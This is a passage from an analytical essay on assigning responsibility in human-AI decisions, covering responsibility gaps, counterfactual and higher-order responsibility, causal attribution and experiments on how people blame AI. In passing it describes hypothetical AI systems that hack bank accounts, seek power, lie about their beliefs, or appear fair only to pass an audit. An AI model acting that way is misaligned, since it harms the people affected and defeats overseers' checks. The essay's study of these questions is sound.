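Under this definition, handing over a decision doesn't remove responsibility for it. In another of their examples, a dean can decide a question alone or refer it to a committee of three. The dean is responsible even for the committee's decisions, because the dean could have guaranteed the opposite result. A manager who can either decide a matter or leave it to software is in the same position.

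The theorem fails if there are three outcomes. Suppose the manager must rule out hiring, rejection or a place on the reserve list, and the software then picks one of the other two. There is never a gap, because the manager could have ruled out whichever outcome the software picks. There is also no dictator, because neither the manager nor the software can guarantee the outcome of their choice. A company that wants to avoid both gaps and dictators might therefore consider whether the decision has to be yes or no.

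### Voting in turn

Some responsibility gaps disappear if the participants act one after another. Suppose the panel votes openly, with the AI system first, then the recruiter, then the manager. There are four ways to reject the candidate.

| AI system | Recruiter | Manager | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Reject | Reject | Nobody |
| Reject | Reject | Accept | Nobody |
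| Reject | Accept | Reject | Manager |
| Accept | Reject | Reject | Recruiter and manager |

When the earlier votes are split, the manager knows that their vote will decide the result. In the bottom row, the recruiter could also have secured the candidate's acceptance by adding a second vote in favour. But the unanimous rejection still leaves a gap in responsibility, because neither the AI system nor the recruiter could have guaranteed acceptance, and the result was already decided when the manager voted.

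The bottom row is an example of diffusion of responsibility, where more than one party is responsible for the same outcome. Each party can blame the other, and each may do less because the other could act. Jiang and Naumov point out that making people act in turn can't remove diffusion that already exists when they act simultaneously. Anyone who could have prevented the outcome without knowing the others' choices could also have prevented it if they had known those choices.

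Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that if parties act in turn with perfect information, only elected dictatorships can avoid diffusion. With just two parties, as in the common arrangement of one person and one AI system, avoiding diffusion requires one of them to be a dictator from the start. Suppose the software can reject an application outright, while a person must confirm each approval. Responsibility for an approval is diffused, because either party could have stopped it. If the software rejects the application, there is a responsibility gap, because neither party is responsible.

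If the person instead makes the final choice in every case, only the person is responsible. Unlike Douer and Meyer's measure, counterfactual responsibility depends on what the person could have done, so it doesn't fall as the person comes to rely on the software.

*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) models a simplified version of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg as a tree of choices. The driver can stop the car or pass control to the autopilot, the autopilot can stop or pass control back, and the driver can then stop or hit the pedestrian. If neither stops the car, the driver and the autopilot are both counterfactually responsible. Naumov proposes removing this diffusion of responsibility by letting only the driver decide when control changes hands. The driver would then be solely responsible for a crash after taking over.

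That would make it clearer whom to blame, but it might also create the kind of liability sink that Porter and colleagues warn about. The tree omits the engineers. It also doesn't show how long the driver has to react, so an option open for two seconds looks the same as one open for an hour.

Naumov also considers "seeing to it", a kind of responsibility that belongs to a party whose action made the outcome unavoidable. In the driving example, this applies only to the driver, who made the last choice. "Seeing to it" also closes some of the gaps in hiring. Software that excludes an applicant sees to it that they don't get the job. When the panel votes in turn and rejects the candidate unanimously, the recruiter sees to the rejection by casting the second vote. When the panel votes simultaneously, the gap remains, because no single vote guarantees a majority.

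Responsibility of this kind can also be divided, as it was in Braham and van Hees's hiring committee. In Naumov's example, a professor's assistant shortlists applicants for a research job in AI ethics, excluding everyone with a background in ethics. The professor then picks someone who has no background in AI either. The assistant ensured that the new hire would lack a background in ethics, and the professor ensured that they would lack one in AI. Responsibility would be divided in the same way if software had made the shortlist.

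### Responsibility for the gap

When nobody is responsible for a bad outcome, Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask whether anyone could have prevented this gap in responsibility. A party is second-order responsible if it could have guaranteed that either the outcome wouldn't happen or somebody would be counterfactually responsible for it.

In the case where all vote in turn to reject the candidate, the AI system and the recruiter are both second-order responsible. If either had voted to accept, the candidate would have been accepted or the manager would have been responsible for the rejection.

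In the original hiring process, if the recruiter rejects an applicant, the recruiter is second-order responsible, because an interview would have left the manager with the power to decide. If the software excludes the applicant, nobody is second-order responsible, since the recruiter might have rejected the applicant anyway. But the software could have ensured that somebody would be responsible at the first or second order, so it is third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that whenever $n$ parties each act once, in turn, and the bad outcome was avoidable, somebody is responsible at an order no higher than $n$.

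An alternative is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome by working together. In the simultaneous 3–0 vote, any two voters could have prevented it, so there are three overlapping groups, and each member can blame the others. Higher-order responsibility can pick out an individual, but it is less directly connected to the harm. An applicant who learns that the software is third-order responsible learns mainly that it acted first. It would be more useful to tell the applicant that the software made the rejection certain.

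Checking a long process for gaps can also be very hard. If a logical formula describes the process, each extra order of responsibility moves the problem two levels up the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems that researchers believe get harder at each level. With three parties, a person can easily check every case by hand.

### What the parties knew

So far, everyone has known how the process works and what has already happened. Naumov and Tao's paper on responsibility gaps also considers imperfect information. In one example, Alice holds a long and a short straw with only the ends showing, and Bob loses an election by drawing the short one. Under the original definition, he is responsible for losing because he could have drawn the long one, even though he had no way to tell which was which.

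The stricter definition of responsibility requires a party to know how to prevent the outcome. Roughly, the same option must work at every choice point that the party can't distinguish from the actual one. A process has no responsibility gap if every path includes someone who knows how to guarantee either outcome, but this is no longer the only way to avoid gaps. In any process without a gap, every path must include someone who knows how to guarantee one outcome and has some way to guarantee the other, even if they don't know what it is. This weaker condition is not enough to rule out gaps. The two conditions describe two kinds of dictatorship, and the processes without gaps lie strictly between them.

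Suppose two applicants look identical on the recruiter's screen, but only one has a licence that the job requires. The recruiter interviews the one without it. On the stricter definition, the recruiter isn't responsible for choosing someone without a licence. Naumov suggests hiding information from some parties to reduce diffusion, but a company could use the same method to protect its managers from responsibility. An auditor should therefore treat the choice of what to show the recruiter as a separate choice event.

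This kind of knowledge fits fairly well into a behavioural account, because the record of a choice event already includes the information shown. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame also requires knowing how likely the party thought each possible situation was. A party's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across those situations, weighted by those likelihoods. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

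*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) includes the agent's beliefs in its definition of responsibility. The agent must also control the action, which Beckers assumes an AI system does when its program runs correctly, and the action must cause the outcome. The paper's definition of causation is a version of the NESS test with the added requirement that some alternative action would not have led to the outcome by the same route. Without this requirement, an assassin's failure to shoot could count as a cause of death merely because it allowed a second assassin's bullet to hit.

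The epistemic condition concerns what the agent believed before acting. Write $a$ for the action taken and $o$ for the outcome. There must be an alternative $a'$ for which either

$$P(o \mid a) > P(o \mid a')$$

or the two probabilities are equal and the agent thought $a$ more likely than $a'$ to cause $o$. In other words, the agent must have passed up a chance to make the outcome less likely, or at least to avoid causing it without making it more likely.

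This can close the gap in the 3–0 vote. Each vote is a cause of the rejection because any two votes are enough to reject, and each vote is necessary to a pair. If the recruiter thought the others might split, voting to accept would have made rejection less likely. If the recruiter was certain that both would reject, voting to accept would at least have avoided causing the rejection. The recruiter is responsible either way. But if a mislabelled button had made the recruiter believe they were voting to accept, they would have caused the rejection without being responsible for it.

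Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the increase in the probability of the outcome to $\alpha$ times the increase in the probability of causing it. Suppose the recruiter thought each of the others had an independent 50% chance of rejecting the candidate. Voting to reject raised the probability of rejection from 1/4 to 3/4, and the probability of causing it from 0 to 3/4, so the degree is $1/2 + 3\alpha/4$. A recruiter who was certain of the other votes has a degree of $\alpha$. Beckers doesn't fix $\alpha$, but the uncertain recruiter is more responsible whenever $\alpha$ is below 2.

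The voting log would be identical for all of these recruiters, because it can't show how likely each one thought the other votes were. Chockler and Halpern suggest a partial solution when they note that legal arguments may depend on what someone should have known. An investigator can estimate this from the information the person was shown, without knowing what they actually believed.

### Attributing errors in a causal model

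Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also judge a party by what it should have done. Their structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines it from the others and from background factors. In the model, an AI system receives a case and gives an answer with a confidence level. If it is confident, its answer is final. If not, it flags the case for a human, who sees the case and the AI's answer before deciding.

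To measure the overall effect of this arrangement, Qi and colleagues compare it with letting the human decide every case. If $\phi = 1$ means that the decision is wrong, the blameworthiness of choosing arrangement $a$ over alternative $a'$ is

$$\delta(a,a') = \max\{0,\; P(\phi=1 \mid M^a) - P(\phi=1 \mid M^{a'})\}$$

where $M^a$ and $M^{a'}$ are the causal models under each arrangement. They allow a discount if the arrangement saves money. This measure applies to the decision to introduce the AI system, which is a different unit from any single mistake it makes.

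One way to attribute responsibility for a single mistake is to consider whether the human would have made it too. If not, the error is classed as avoidable, and the AI system and whoever designed its flagging rule are responsible. If so, the error is classed as inevitable. The human is then responsible if the AI system flagged the case, and the AI system and the designer are responsible if it didn't.

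They tested the scheme on chest X-rays, using a weaker neural network as the AI system and a stronger one in place of a doctor. There were 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, of which the AI system had flagged only two. The simulated doctor was therefore responsible for two errors out of 158.

Flagging the 83 inevitable errors that the AI system didn't flag would have changed nothing, because the simulated doctor would also have been wrong. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI system and the designer responsible for them because, they argue, a responsible AI system should always consider asking for help. That standard is reasonable, but it isn't counterfactual. Counting only the errors that flagging would have prevented would reduce the number attributed to the AI system and the designer from 156 to 73.

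The scheme works less well when the AI's answer influences the human. Suppose that in a flagged case, a doctor who would have been right alone changes the diagnosis to match the AI's wrong answer. Under the scheme, the error is avoidable, so the AI system and the designer of the flagging rule are responsible, even though the rule worked and the doctor made the final choice. It is also hard to know what a real doctor would have decided alone. Qi and colleagues could run their second network on every image, but a hospital would have to pay doctors to read all the cases the AI system was supposed to spare them.

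### How people judge a human and an AI sharing a task

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tested whether people reason about shared tasks in these ways. They showed 50 participants a car that had to cross an 8-by-8 grid to reach a workplace on time. Only the human in the car knew about road closures, only the AI driver knew which traffic spots were congested, and neither knew about accidents. One of them started driving, and at some point the AI asked whether to switch drivers. The human then decided who would drive the rest of the way.

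Each participant saw 16 journeys, all of which failed, and rated the responsibility of the human and the AI from 0 to 100. The journeys formed eight pairs. In each pair, the car took the same route and the human made the same decision about switching, but the opposite decision would have succeeded on only one of the two grids.

The researchers predicted the human's responsibility from two quantities. One, $P$, is the probability that the car would have arrived on time if the human had made the opposite decision. The other, $\pi$, is how strongly one would have expected the human to make that opposite decision, given what the human knew. Their formula is

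$$r_H = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\pi + \alpha_3P + \alpha_4\pi P$$

with the four weights estimated from the ratings. For the AI, they used the probability of success if it had not driven at all, together with whatever responsibility participants had not assigned to the human.

Participants rated the human about 6.5 points more responsible when the opposite decision would have succeeded. The 95% credible interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so the effect may be very small. They also held the human more responsible when the decision was poor given what the human knew. The AI's average rating was lower than the human's and did not change with the quality of the human's decision.

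The formula predicted the average ratings of the human well, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 16 journeys, compared with only 0.38 for the number of steps the human had driven. For the AI, the number of steps driven was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64 for the formula, although ratings of the AI varied little between journeys.

A version of the formula with only $\pi$ predicted the ratings for the human almost as well as the full formula, while a version with only $P$ did worst of the six that the researchers compared. The participants seem to have cared more about whether the human had good reason to choose differently than about whether the human could have prevented the delay. This favours Beckers's approach over a purely counterfactual one, at least as a description of how people judge other people.

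Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. The full formula was the best of the six for only three of the 50 participants. For 21, the best predictor of the human's responsibility was how long the human had driven. Members of a jury or disciplinary panel might therefore agree on every fact but apply quite different tests.

Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also held a human more responsible than an AI when the AI had given the orders. They read about an AI that told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did so. On average, they rated the person's causal role at 83 and the AI's at 57, and their blame ratings differed similarly. Their counterfactual judgements about the two did not differ significantly, so a test based only on who could have prevented the theft would not explain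 why they blamed the person more.

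## Observable behaviour or states of mind

Suppose two recruiters read the same application on the same screen and both reject the applicant. The first does so because a required licence is missing, and the second because they dislike the applicant's surname. Their choice events differ only in the chooser and the time, but most people would blame only the second recruiter. Anyone who leaves states of mind out of the analysis has to explain how to tell these cases apart, or why the difference doesn't matter for their purpose.

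### What outsiders can check

The simplest argument for behavioural units is that people who distrust one another can check them. In a dispute over a rejected job application, the applicant's lawyer and the company can both see in the log that the recruiter pressed "reject" at 10:42, but they have no such record of what the recruiter was thinking.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that intent in law has never been simply a matter of someone's inner state. One of its examples is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case about a man who agreed in writing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court rejected this defence because it judged his intent by what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the other party. Gervais and Nay add that criminal courts ordinarily infer intent from circumstantial evidence.

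The farm case is the better example because Zehmer's private intention didn't matter. Proving that he was joking wouldn't have helped him. In a criminal trial, intent usually does matter and the circumstances are only evidence of it, so a defendant can still argue that the inference from them is wrong.

People can also disagree about what belongs in a behavioural record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes Keyne, who hands his wallet to a mugger demanding his money or his life. He controlled his arm, so in one sense he could have refused, but in another he couldn't, because any reasonable person values their life far more than their wallet. Watching the robbery more closely wouldn't settle how many options he had. An auditor who applies Simon's test of physical possibility would count two, but would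 be adopting a convention by using that test.

### The same test for people, companies and machines

Behavioural units also work for choosers whose mental states are disputed. An auditor can ask what the recruiter, the company and the software each selected, and from which options, without deciding whether a company has a mind or software has intentions.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) build a theory of "mind-less morality". In their theory, an agent can change its state both in response to stimuli and without them, and can also change the rules by which its state changes. They define morality as a threshold on features that an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

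For the hiring software, the threshold might be that changing only an applicant's age must not move them more than five places in the ranking. If changing an applicant's age from 35 to 55 moves them down 30 places, the software is evil in this sense, whether or not it meant to discriminate, provided that it counts as an agent. That doesn't make the software responsible, because Floridi and Sanders separate being a moral agent from being responsible. Their test can establish that something went wrong before anyone knows who is responsible.

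Whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders's term for the set of features an observer looks at. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this idea to argue against them by contrasting the user's view of a program with the designer's. When a program follows a table of instructions that it can't modify, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral agent, and the paper holds its designer fully responsible for what it does. A company could make its software look more independent than it is by describing it only as applicants see it, so an auditor should ask for the designer's view too.

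Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* describes James's view that the brain has no separate decision-making stage either, and that sensory and motor processes select actions directly. He compares people to a wall-following robot with a few simple modules, which seems to have goals and a strategy although none of its parts makes decisions. If he is right, an investigator can easily find the recruiter's button press but may find no moment of decision in the recruiter's brain.

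In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) would count a system as an intentional agent if there are good explanatory reasons to attribute beliefs and goals to it. A successful explanation is evidence that the system really has them, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The system's parts can all be mindless, as human cells are. List thinks many AI systems have beliefs and desires by this test.

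Like the behavioural account, List's test treats people and machines equally. But an auditor using it would have to work out the best explanation of the software's behaviour before deciding whether the software had made a decision, which takes much longer than reading the log.

### What choosers report about themselves

An investigator can ask the recruiter for their reasons, but the recruiter may lie or be mistaken. People can also be wrong about what they were able to do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Fred feels that he can resist a cigarette but can't, and Fanny feels too weak to resist one but could with a little effort. These cases are invented, so they show only that such mistakes are possible. Douer and Meyer's study provides some empirical evidence, because its students seemed to judge their own contribution by how good they thought the system was.

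People's views of their own responsibility can also depend on whom they work with. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 302 people to imagine approving bank loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. In the story, an audit found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, but nothing indicated which member had made the mistake. On a scale from 0 (not responsible) to 100 (responsible), participants rated themselves 48 on average with an AI partner and 41 with a human partner. In a similar study of 296 people, whose imagined team had lent customers more than they could repay, the averages were 59 with an AI partner and 48 with a human partner.

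The participants' conduct was the same whichever partner they had, so their answers reflected more than that conduct. But they were judging an imagined event, and someone who had really approved the loans could draw on memories of doing so.

States of mind are harder to establish for AI systems. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, discusses two ways of finding out what a language model believes. One treats the probability that the model will assent to a sentence as its degree of belief in that sentence. This works only if the model's sole aim is to tell the truth. A model that is lying or sparing someone's feelings will probably say things it doesn't believe, and in those cases an investigator most needs to distinguish what it says from what it believes.

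The other method uses trained probes to detect beliefs in the model's internal activity. Probes that appear to work can fail on a new task, or even on a negated sentence. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that identifying beliefs and desires inside AI systems will be infeasible for the foreseeable future. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the failure of particular probes in studies published between 2022 and 2024.

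A defender of the mental-state account can accept all of this and look for better evidence. The recruiter's messages to colleagues may reveal a dislike of certain surnames, and so may a comparison of how the recruiter treated similar applicants with different surnames. Neither kind of evidence depends on the recruiter's honesty or self-knowledge. But both are about what the recruiter did, so evidence about states of mind will often be evidence about behaviour.

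### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016) argues in *Faultless responsibility* that ethics is poorly suited to cases where everyone's motives are good but the result is bad, because it concentrates on intentions. If Alice means to do one thing, Bob means to do another, and their actions together cause a third, it doesn't follow that they meant to cause the third. Nobody is then responsible for it under a theory that requires intention.

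Floridi starts from the result instead. Investigators identify the harm and then every agent that helped cause it. They treat each of these agents as fully responsible unless it can show it wasn't involved. The agents change their behaviour, and the process repeats until the result is acceptable. The agents can include artificial ones that regulate their own actions, interact with others and learn. Floridi takes the idea from the way engineers train neural networks, by passing errors at the output back through the network to adjust its connections. He also draws on strict liability, the legal rule that makes an animal's keeper pay for the damage it does even if nobody proves the keeper was careless.

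Floridi illustrates his account of responsibility with two decisions of the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side. In 1948 the court ruled that if a third joins them, all three are fully responsible, because each can easily correct the situation. Boats on the river Merwede could moor up to three abreast. In 1931 the court ruled that when a fourth tied up alongside three others, only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to correct the situation. On his account, the rulings differ because of how easily each party could have fixed the problem, not because of what anyone intended. An investigator can often establish how easy it was from the options each party had.

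Suppose nobody over 50 reaches the shortlist in any of the five hiring rounds. Someone chose the training records in good faith, someone else set the cutoff to save time, and the recruiter carefully read every application on the screen. Under Floridi's default, all three are fully responsible. His boats example suggests excusing the recruiter, who can't change the cutoff, while the person who set it can.

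Floridi recognises that holding people responsible without fault can seem unfair. He replies, first, that life is sometimes unfair in this way, and people do find themselves responsible for things they couldn't have prevented. Second, he argues that everyone should know the rule beforehand, so they can watch themselves and one another, as Dutch cyclists can. This second reply is more convincing for cyclists than for employees. Floridi concedes that a successful executive can challenge an immoral proposal from the boss more easily than a junior employee can. He also worries that the rule could make people too cautious and stifle innovation.

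A defender of the mental-state account could welcome this as a system of incentives but deny that it has much to do with moral responsibility. Floridi gives some support to that response because, although he describes the agents as morally answerable for the result, and so open to blame, he also says that the purpose is to prevent harm rather than to blame or punish anyone.

### Legal standards for agents without intentions

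Many legal rules make liability depend on intention. If AI systems have no intentions, a company might escape such rules by using software in place of an employee. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to prevent this. Where necessary, the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Otherwise, it should apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, which doesn't depend on anyone's actual state of mind. In either case, the people and organisations behind the program are liable, and they shouldn't owe less care because they used a program instead of a person.

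Ayres and Balkin think the law's best reason for considering human intentions is to protect liberty. In American law, public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this protection, people might be afraid to take part in public debate. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court similarly required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the defendant had some subjective understanding of the threat. A program has no political liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself for fear of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

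Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with malice. They compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product and would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the system and filtering its output.

A human who publishes the invented crimes does have intentions, so Ayres and Balkin would mostly apply the ordinary rules to that person. If the person wrote the prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, the law should treat this as malice. Their argument therefore supports leaving out states of mind only for the software's part in a joint decision.

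Intentions may matter for reasons other than protecting liberty. Gervais and Nay point out that criminal law also uses them to distinguish deliberate wrongdoing from accidents and to set punishments. Objective standards are therefore easier to defend for compensation than for punishment.

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems can't have intentions because they lack minds, so responsibility must always rest with a human. They object that the law already attributes intent to corporations, which have no minds. But the disagreement seems smaller than Gervais and Nay suggest, because Ayres and Balkin also propose attributing intentions to programs when this is useful, and both articles would hold humans and organisations responsible for the harm.

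### The same act under the same threat

The main objection to behavioural units is that identical choices can deserve different amounts of blame. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Kurt takes John's lunch. We would normally blame him, but not if a bully forced him to take it or if he reasonably mistook the lunch for his own.

An investigator can account for many ordinary excuses by recording more of the circumstances. The record can include the bully's threat, or the fact that the two lunch bags looked alike, without any claim about what Kurt was thinking. The cases of the licence and the surname are harder, because both recruiters had the same information and nobody threatened either of them.

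*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) describes cases in which the threat and the action are the same but the person's state of mind differs. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. In one version, Jones always sticks to his decisions and pays no attention to the threat. In another, he panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear. In a third, he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he still acts for his original reasons.

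According to Frankfurt, the threat excuses only the version of Jones who panicked, and even he may be responsible for his earlier decision. A record of the decision, the threat and the act would be the same for all three versions of Jones.

Frankfurt admits that it would be very hard to know whether the third Jones acted from his original reasons, from fear or from both. A defender of behavioural units can add that investigators shouldn't base a verdict on differences they can't detect. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that the differences are irrelevant to blame. Investigators will sometimes have evidence of them, for example if Jones told a friend why he acted.

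### Choices with only one outcome

Frankfurt's best-known case is also a problem for counterfactual responsibility, which requires the power to prevent the outcome. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and watches him. If Jones shows any sign of deciding against it, Black will make him do it anyway, perhaps by hypnosis or manipulating his brain. Jones shows no such sign and performs the action for his own reasons.

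Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black never intervened. If so, people can be responsible for things they couldn't have avoided.

This also causes trouble for the definition of a choice event, which requires at least two available options. Suppose the hiring software has a hidden rule that changes any "interview" decision for a certain applicant to "reject". A recruiter who doesn't know about the rule presses "reject" because of the applicant's surname. If only one option was really available, the recruiter's decision was not a choice event, and the record would leave out an act of prejudice.

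*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common defence of the requirement for alternatives, known as the "flicker of freedom". Black has to detect some sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, and Jones could have produced that sign, so Jones had at least a slight alternative. It may be too slight to support responsibility. In one of Frankfurt's footnotes the sign is a twitch of the face, and it is hard to see how the ability to twitch could make anyone responsible.

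The recruiter had a substantial alternative, which was to press "interview", even though the software would have reversed that choice. An auditor can record a choice between two buttons and note separately that the applicant's rejection was already certain. A button that returns an error message is different because the recruiter can see that it doesn't work. The recruiter's options at the screen therefore depend partly on what it shows, which an auditor can also check.

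List also thinks free will requires alternatives. When the Church asked Martin Luther to reaffirm or renounce his criticisms, he allegedly replied, "Here I stand; I can do no other." List argues that Luther could have renounced them, though only by abandoning his values. That seems right about Luther, but it doesn't answer Frankfurt, because Jones is limited by another person's power rather than by his own values.

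According to Holton's notes on Frankfurt, Frankfurt prefers the principle that a person is not responsible for an act if they did it only because they couldn't have done otherwise. To apply this principle, an investigator has to know why the person acted, and a list of the person's options can't show that.

### Following a rule and being committed to it

Fleig-Goldstein argues that behaving in line with a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being answerable to it. It isn't necessary because we hold people accountable for breaking norms, and it isn't sufficient because the act must also have the right relation to the agent. For example, two programs that rank applications might both ignore age, one because it is committed to fairness and the other because the applications didn't mention age.

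On this view, a commitment is more than a tendency to behave in a certain way. Someone can be committed to fighting climate change while admitting that they do too little about it, as long as they accept criticism and try to do better. An agent committed to a norm deserves praise for following it and, at first sight, blame for violating it. A system without that commitment merely conforms when it follows the norm and shows incompetence when it doesn't.

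Fleig-Goldstein proposes a more demanding behavioural test than bare conformity. It tests for a "meta-reflective capacity", the ability to keep performing as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when internal limits change. For example, an auditor might sharply reduce the hiring software's computing time. If the software found another way to rank applicants as fairly as it could in the time available, this would be evidence of a commitment to fairness. If it became less fair than it needed to be, this would count against such a commitment. Fleig-Goldstein claims that the capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment.

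Evaluators can run this test without looking inside the system, so it is an objection to limited behavioural records but not to behavioural evidence in general. The test may still give the wrong answer, because software that aimed only to appear fair to auditors might adapt to the lost computing time just as well. To rule this out, the evaluator would need to find a case in which being fair and appearing fair led to different rankings.

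### Whom people blame

Many of these arguments rely on what readers will think about an example. In two sets of experiments from 2026, researchers asked larger groups of people about cases involving humans and AI.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five studies of British and American participants. In the first, 50 people read about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI an average of 78 for blame and 80 for causing the losses, compared with 45 and 42 for the user. When participants explained their ratings, 26% of the responses referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm.

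The researchers then varied how much the AI decided for itself, and in another study they swapped the human and the AI. They reported average blame ratings.

| What the party did | If it was the human | If it was the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked accounts because of that order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other to make money | 50 | 25 |
| Chose hacking as the way to make money | 94 | 74 |

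Participants rated humans 20 to 40 points higher than AI systems for the same act, so they considered more than what each party did. But they didn't always blame the human most. An AI that chose to hack got 74, while the user who had asked it for money got 50. The ratings for humans and AI systems in each row come from different groups of participants, so the exact gaps are less reliable than the general pattern.

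In another version, the AI set its own goal of gaining power and decided to hack accounts to achieve it. Its average blame rating was 73, almost the same as when it had chosen only the method.

Participants also changed their ratings of the user when the story mentioned more parties. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the user lower but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In the last study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, this description lowered the user's average blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. It made little difference when the user had ordered the crime.

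Nyilasy and colleagues found that when a human works with an AI system and it is unclear which of them made a mistake, people assign more of the responsibility to the human. In one study, 602 people read about an employee who processed loans with either an AI system or another employee. The team had either falsified customers' finances or put the wrong file numbers on their applications. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale where 100 meant the first employee was fully responsible. The average rating was about 65 when the partner was an AI system and between 51 and 54 when it was another employee. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

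To explain this, Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants which team member had more autonomy. They thought the employee had much more autonomy than an AI partner, but only slightly more than a human one. In a statistical analysis, this difference in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that having an AI partner added to the employee's responsibility. In another study, of 601 people, participants rated the AI as having less of a mind than a human colleague, but these ratings didn't explain how they divided responsibility.

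Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people care more about whether a team member is free to act than about its mental abilities. They may be right, but the study measured the two quite differently. Participants judged autonomy by comparing the team members on the same kind of scale they had just used for responsibility. For mental abilities, participants rated only the partner, on a separate seven-point scale. Autonomy might have predicted responsibility better partly because the autonomy question was more like the responsibility question.

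These experiments suggest that people judge by what happened when they know it, and otherwise tend to assume that the human was responsible. Even when they know what happened, they judge humans more harshly than AI systems for the same act. Beliefs about freedom and control probably explain part of the difference, and there is less evidence that people are estimating how much of a mind the AI has. All the cases were fictional and set in banking, so people might judge doctors or recruiters differently. The results also don't show that these judgements are fair.

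### Establishing the choice before judging blame

One compromise is to identify the decision by behaviour and then use evidence about minds to judge blame. This works well for the two recruiters. The log shows that each of them rejected the applicant, and their messages may show why. The investigator also knows from the log whose motives to examine and at what time, which is better than starting with a general inquiry into the company's attitudes. For the software's ranking, there may be no useful evidence about a mind, so the investigator turns to the people who designed and deployed the software.

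Some defenders of the mental-state account would deny that a decision requires a choice event. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina argues that a decision is a state of mind and not an action, since someone can decide to do something and then be unable to do it. Suppose the manager decides to reject every applicant with a foreign surname, but the company cancels the round before the manager sees anyone. The manager has still made a decision, even though no choice event has occurred.

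Babushkina also thinks that responsibility for decisions made with AI begins before the final choice, when people consider whether they have good reason to believe the system's output. In her example, someone must decide whether to adopt an animal they can't see. Software with a reportedly high success rate classifies it from a photo as a dog. But the software recognises wolves by the snow in the background, so it could easily mistake a wolf in a field for a dog. Babushkina would want to know why the person believed the software, but a log would show only that they adopted the animal.

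An auditor can partly answer this objection by recording what the person knew or could have found out about the software's tests. The record would still omit the manager's unused plan. That omission matters a lot to a company deciding whether to keep the manager, but little to someone investigating who caused a particular rejection, because the plan didn't cause any.

Defenders of the behavioural account find it harder to accept judging blame by evidence about minds. Floridi is concerned with cases where such evidence would clear everyone but the harm would remain. Ayres and Balkin would accept such evidence for humans but not for programs, because requiring proof of a program's intentions could let companies avoid liability. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat a program's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without regarding this as a discovery about the program's mind.

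In the bank-hacking experiments, participants blamed the user much less when the researchers described the AI as two components, so the way an investigator divides a process can affect how people later assign blame. A disciplinary panel that saw the hiring software as five modules might be more lenient with the recruiter than one that saw it as a single system. The investigator could show the panel both descriptions and ask whether its verdict depends on which one it uses.

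The compromise also gives an incomplete answer when nobody over 50 is shortlisted in five rounds, even though everyone involved meant well. Looking into their motives may show that nobody deserves blame, but the company could still owe the applicants compensation and a different cutoff.

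## Empty approvals and influence before the choice

An investigator who ignores motives can still misread a human choice. One person might approve a decision without looking at the case, while another thinks hard about a case, but only after software has settled most of what matters. In both cases, the log lists a human chooser, a time and the option taken.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

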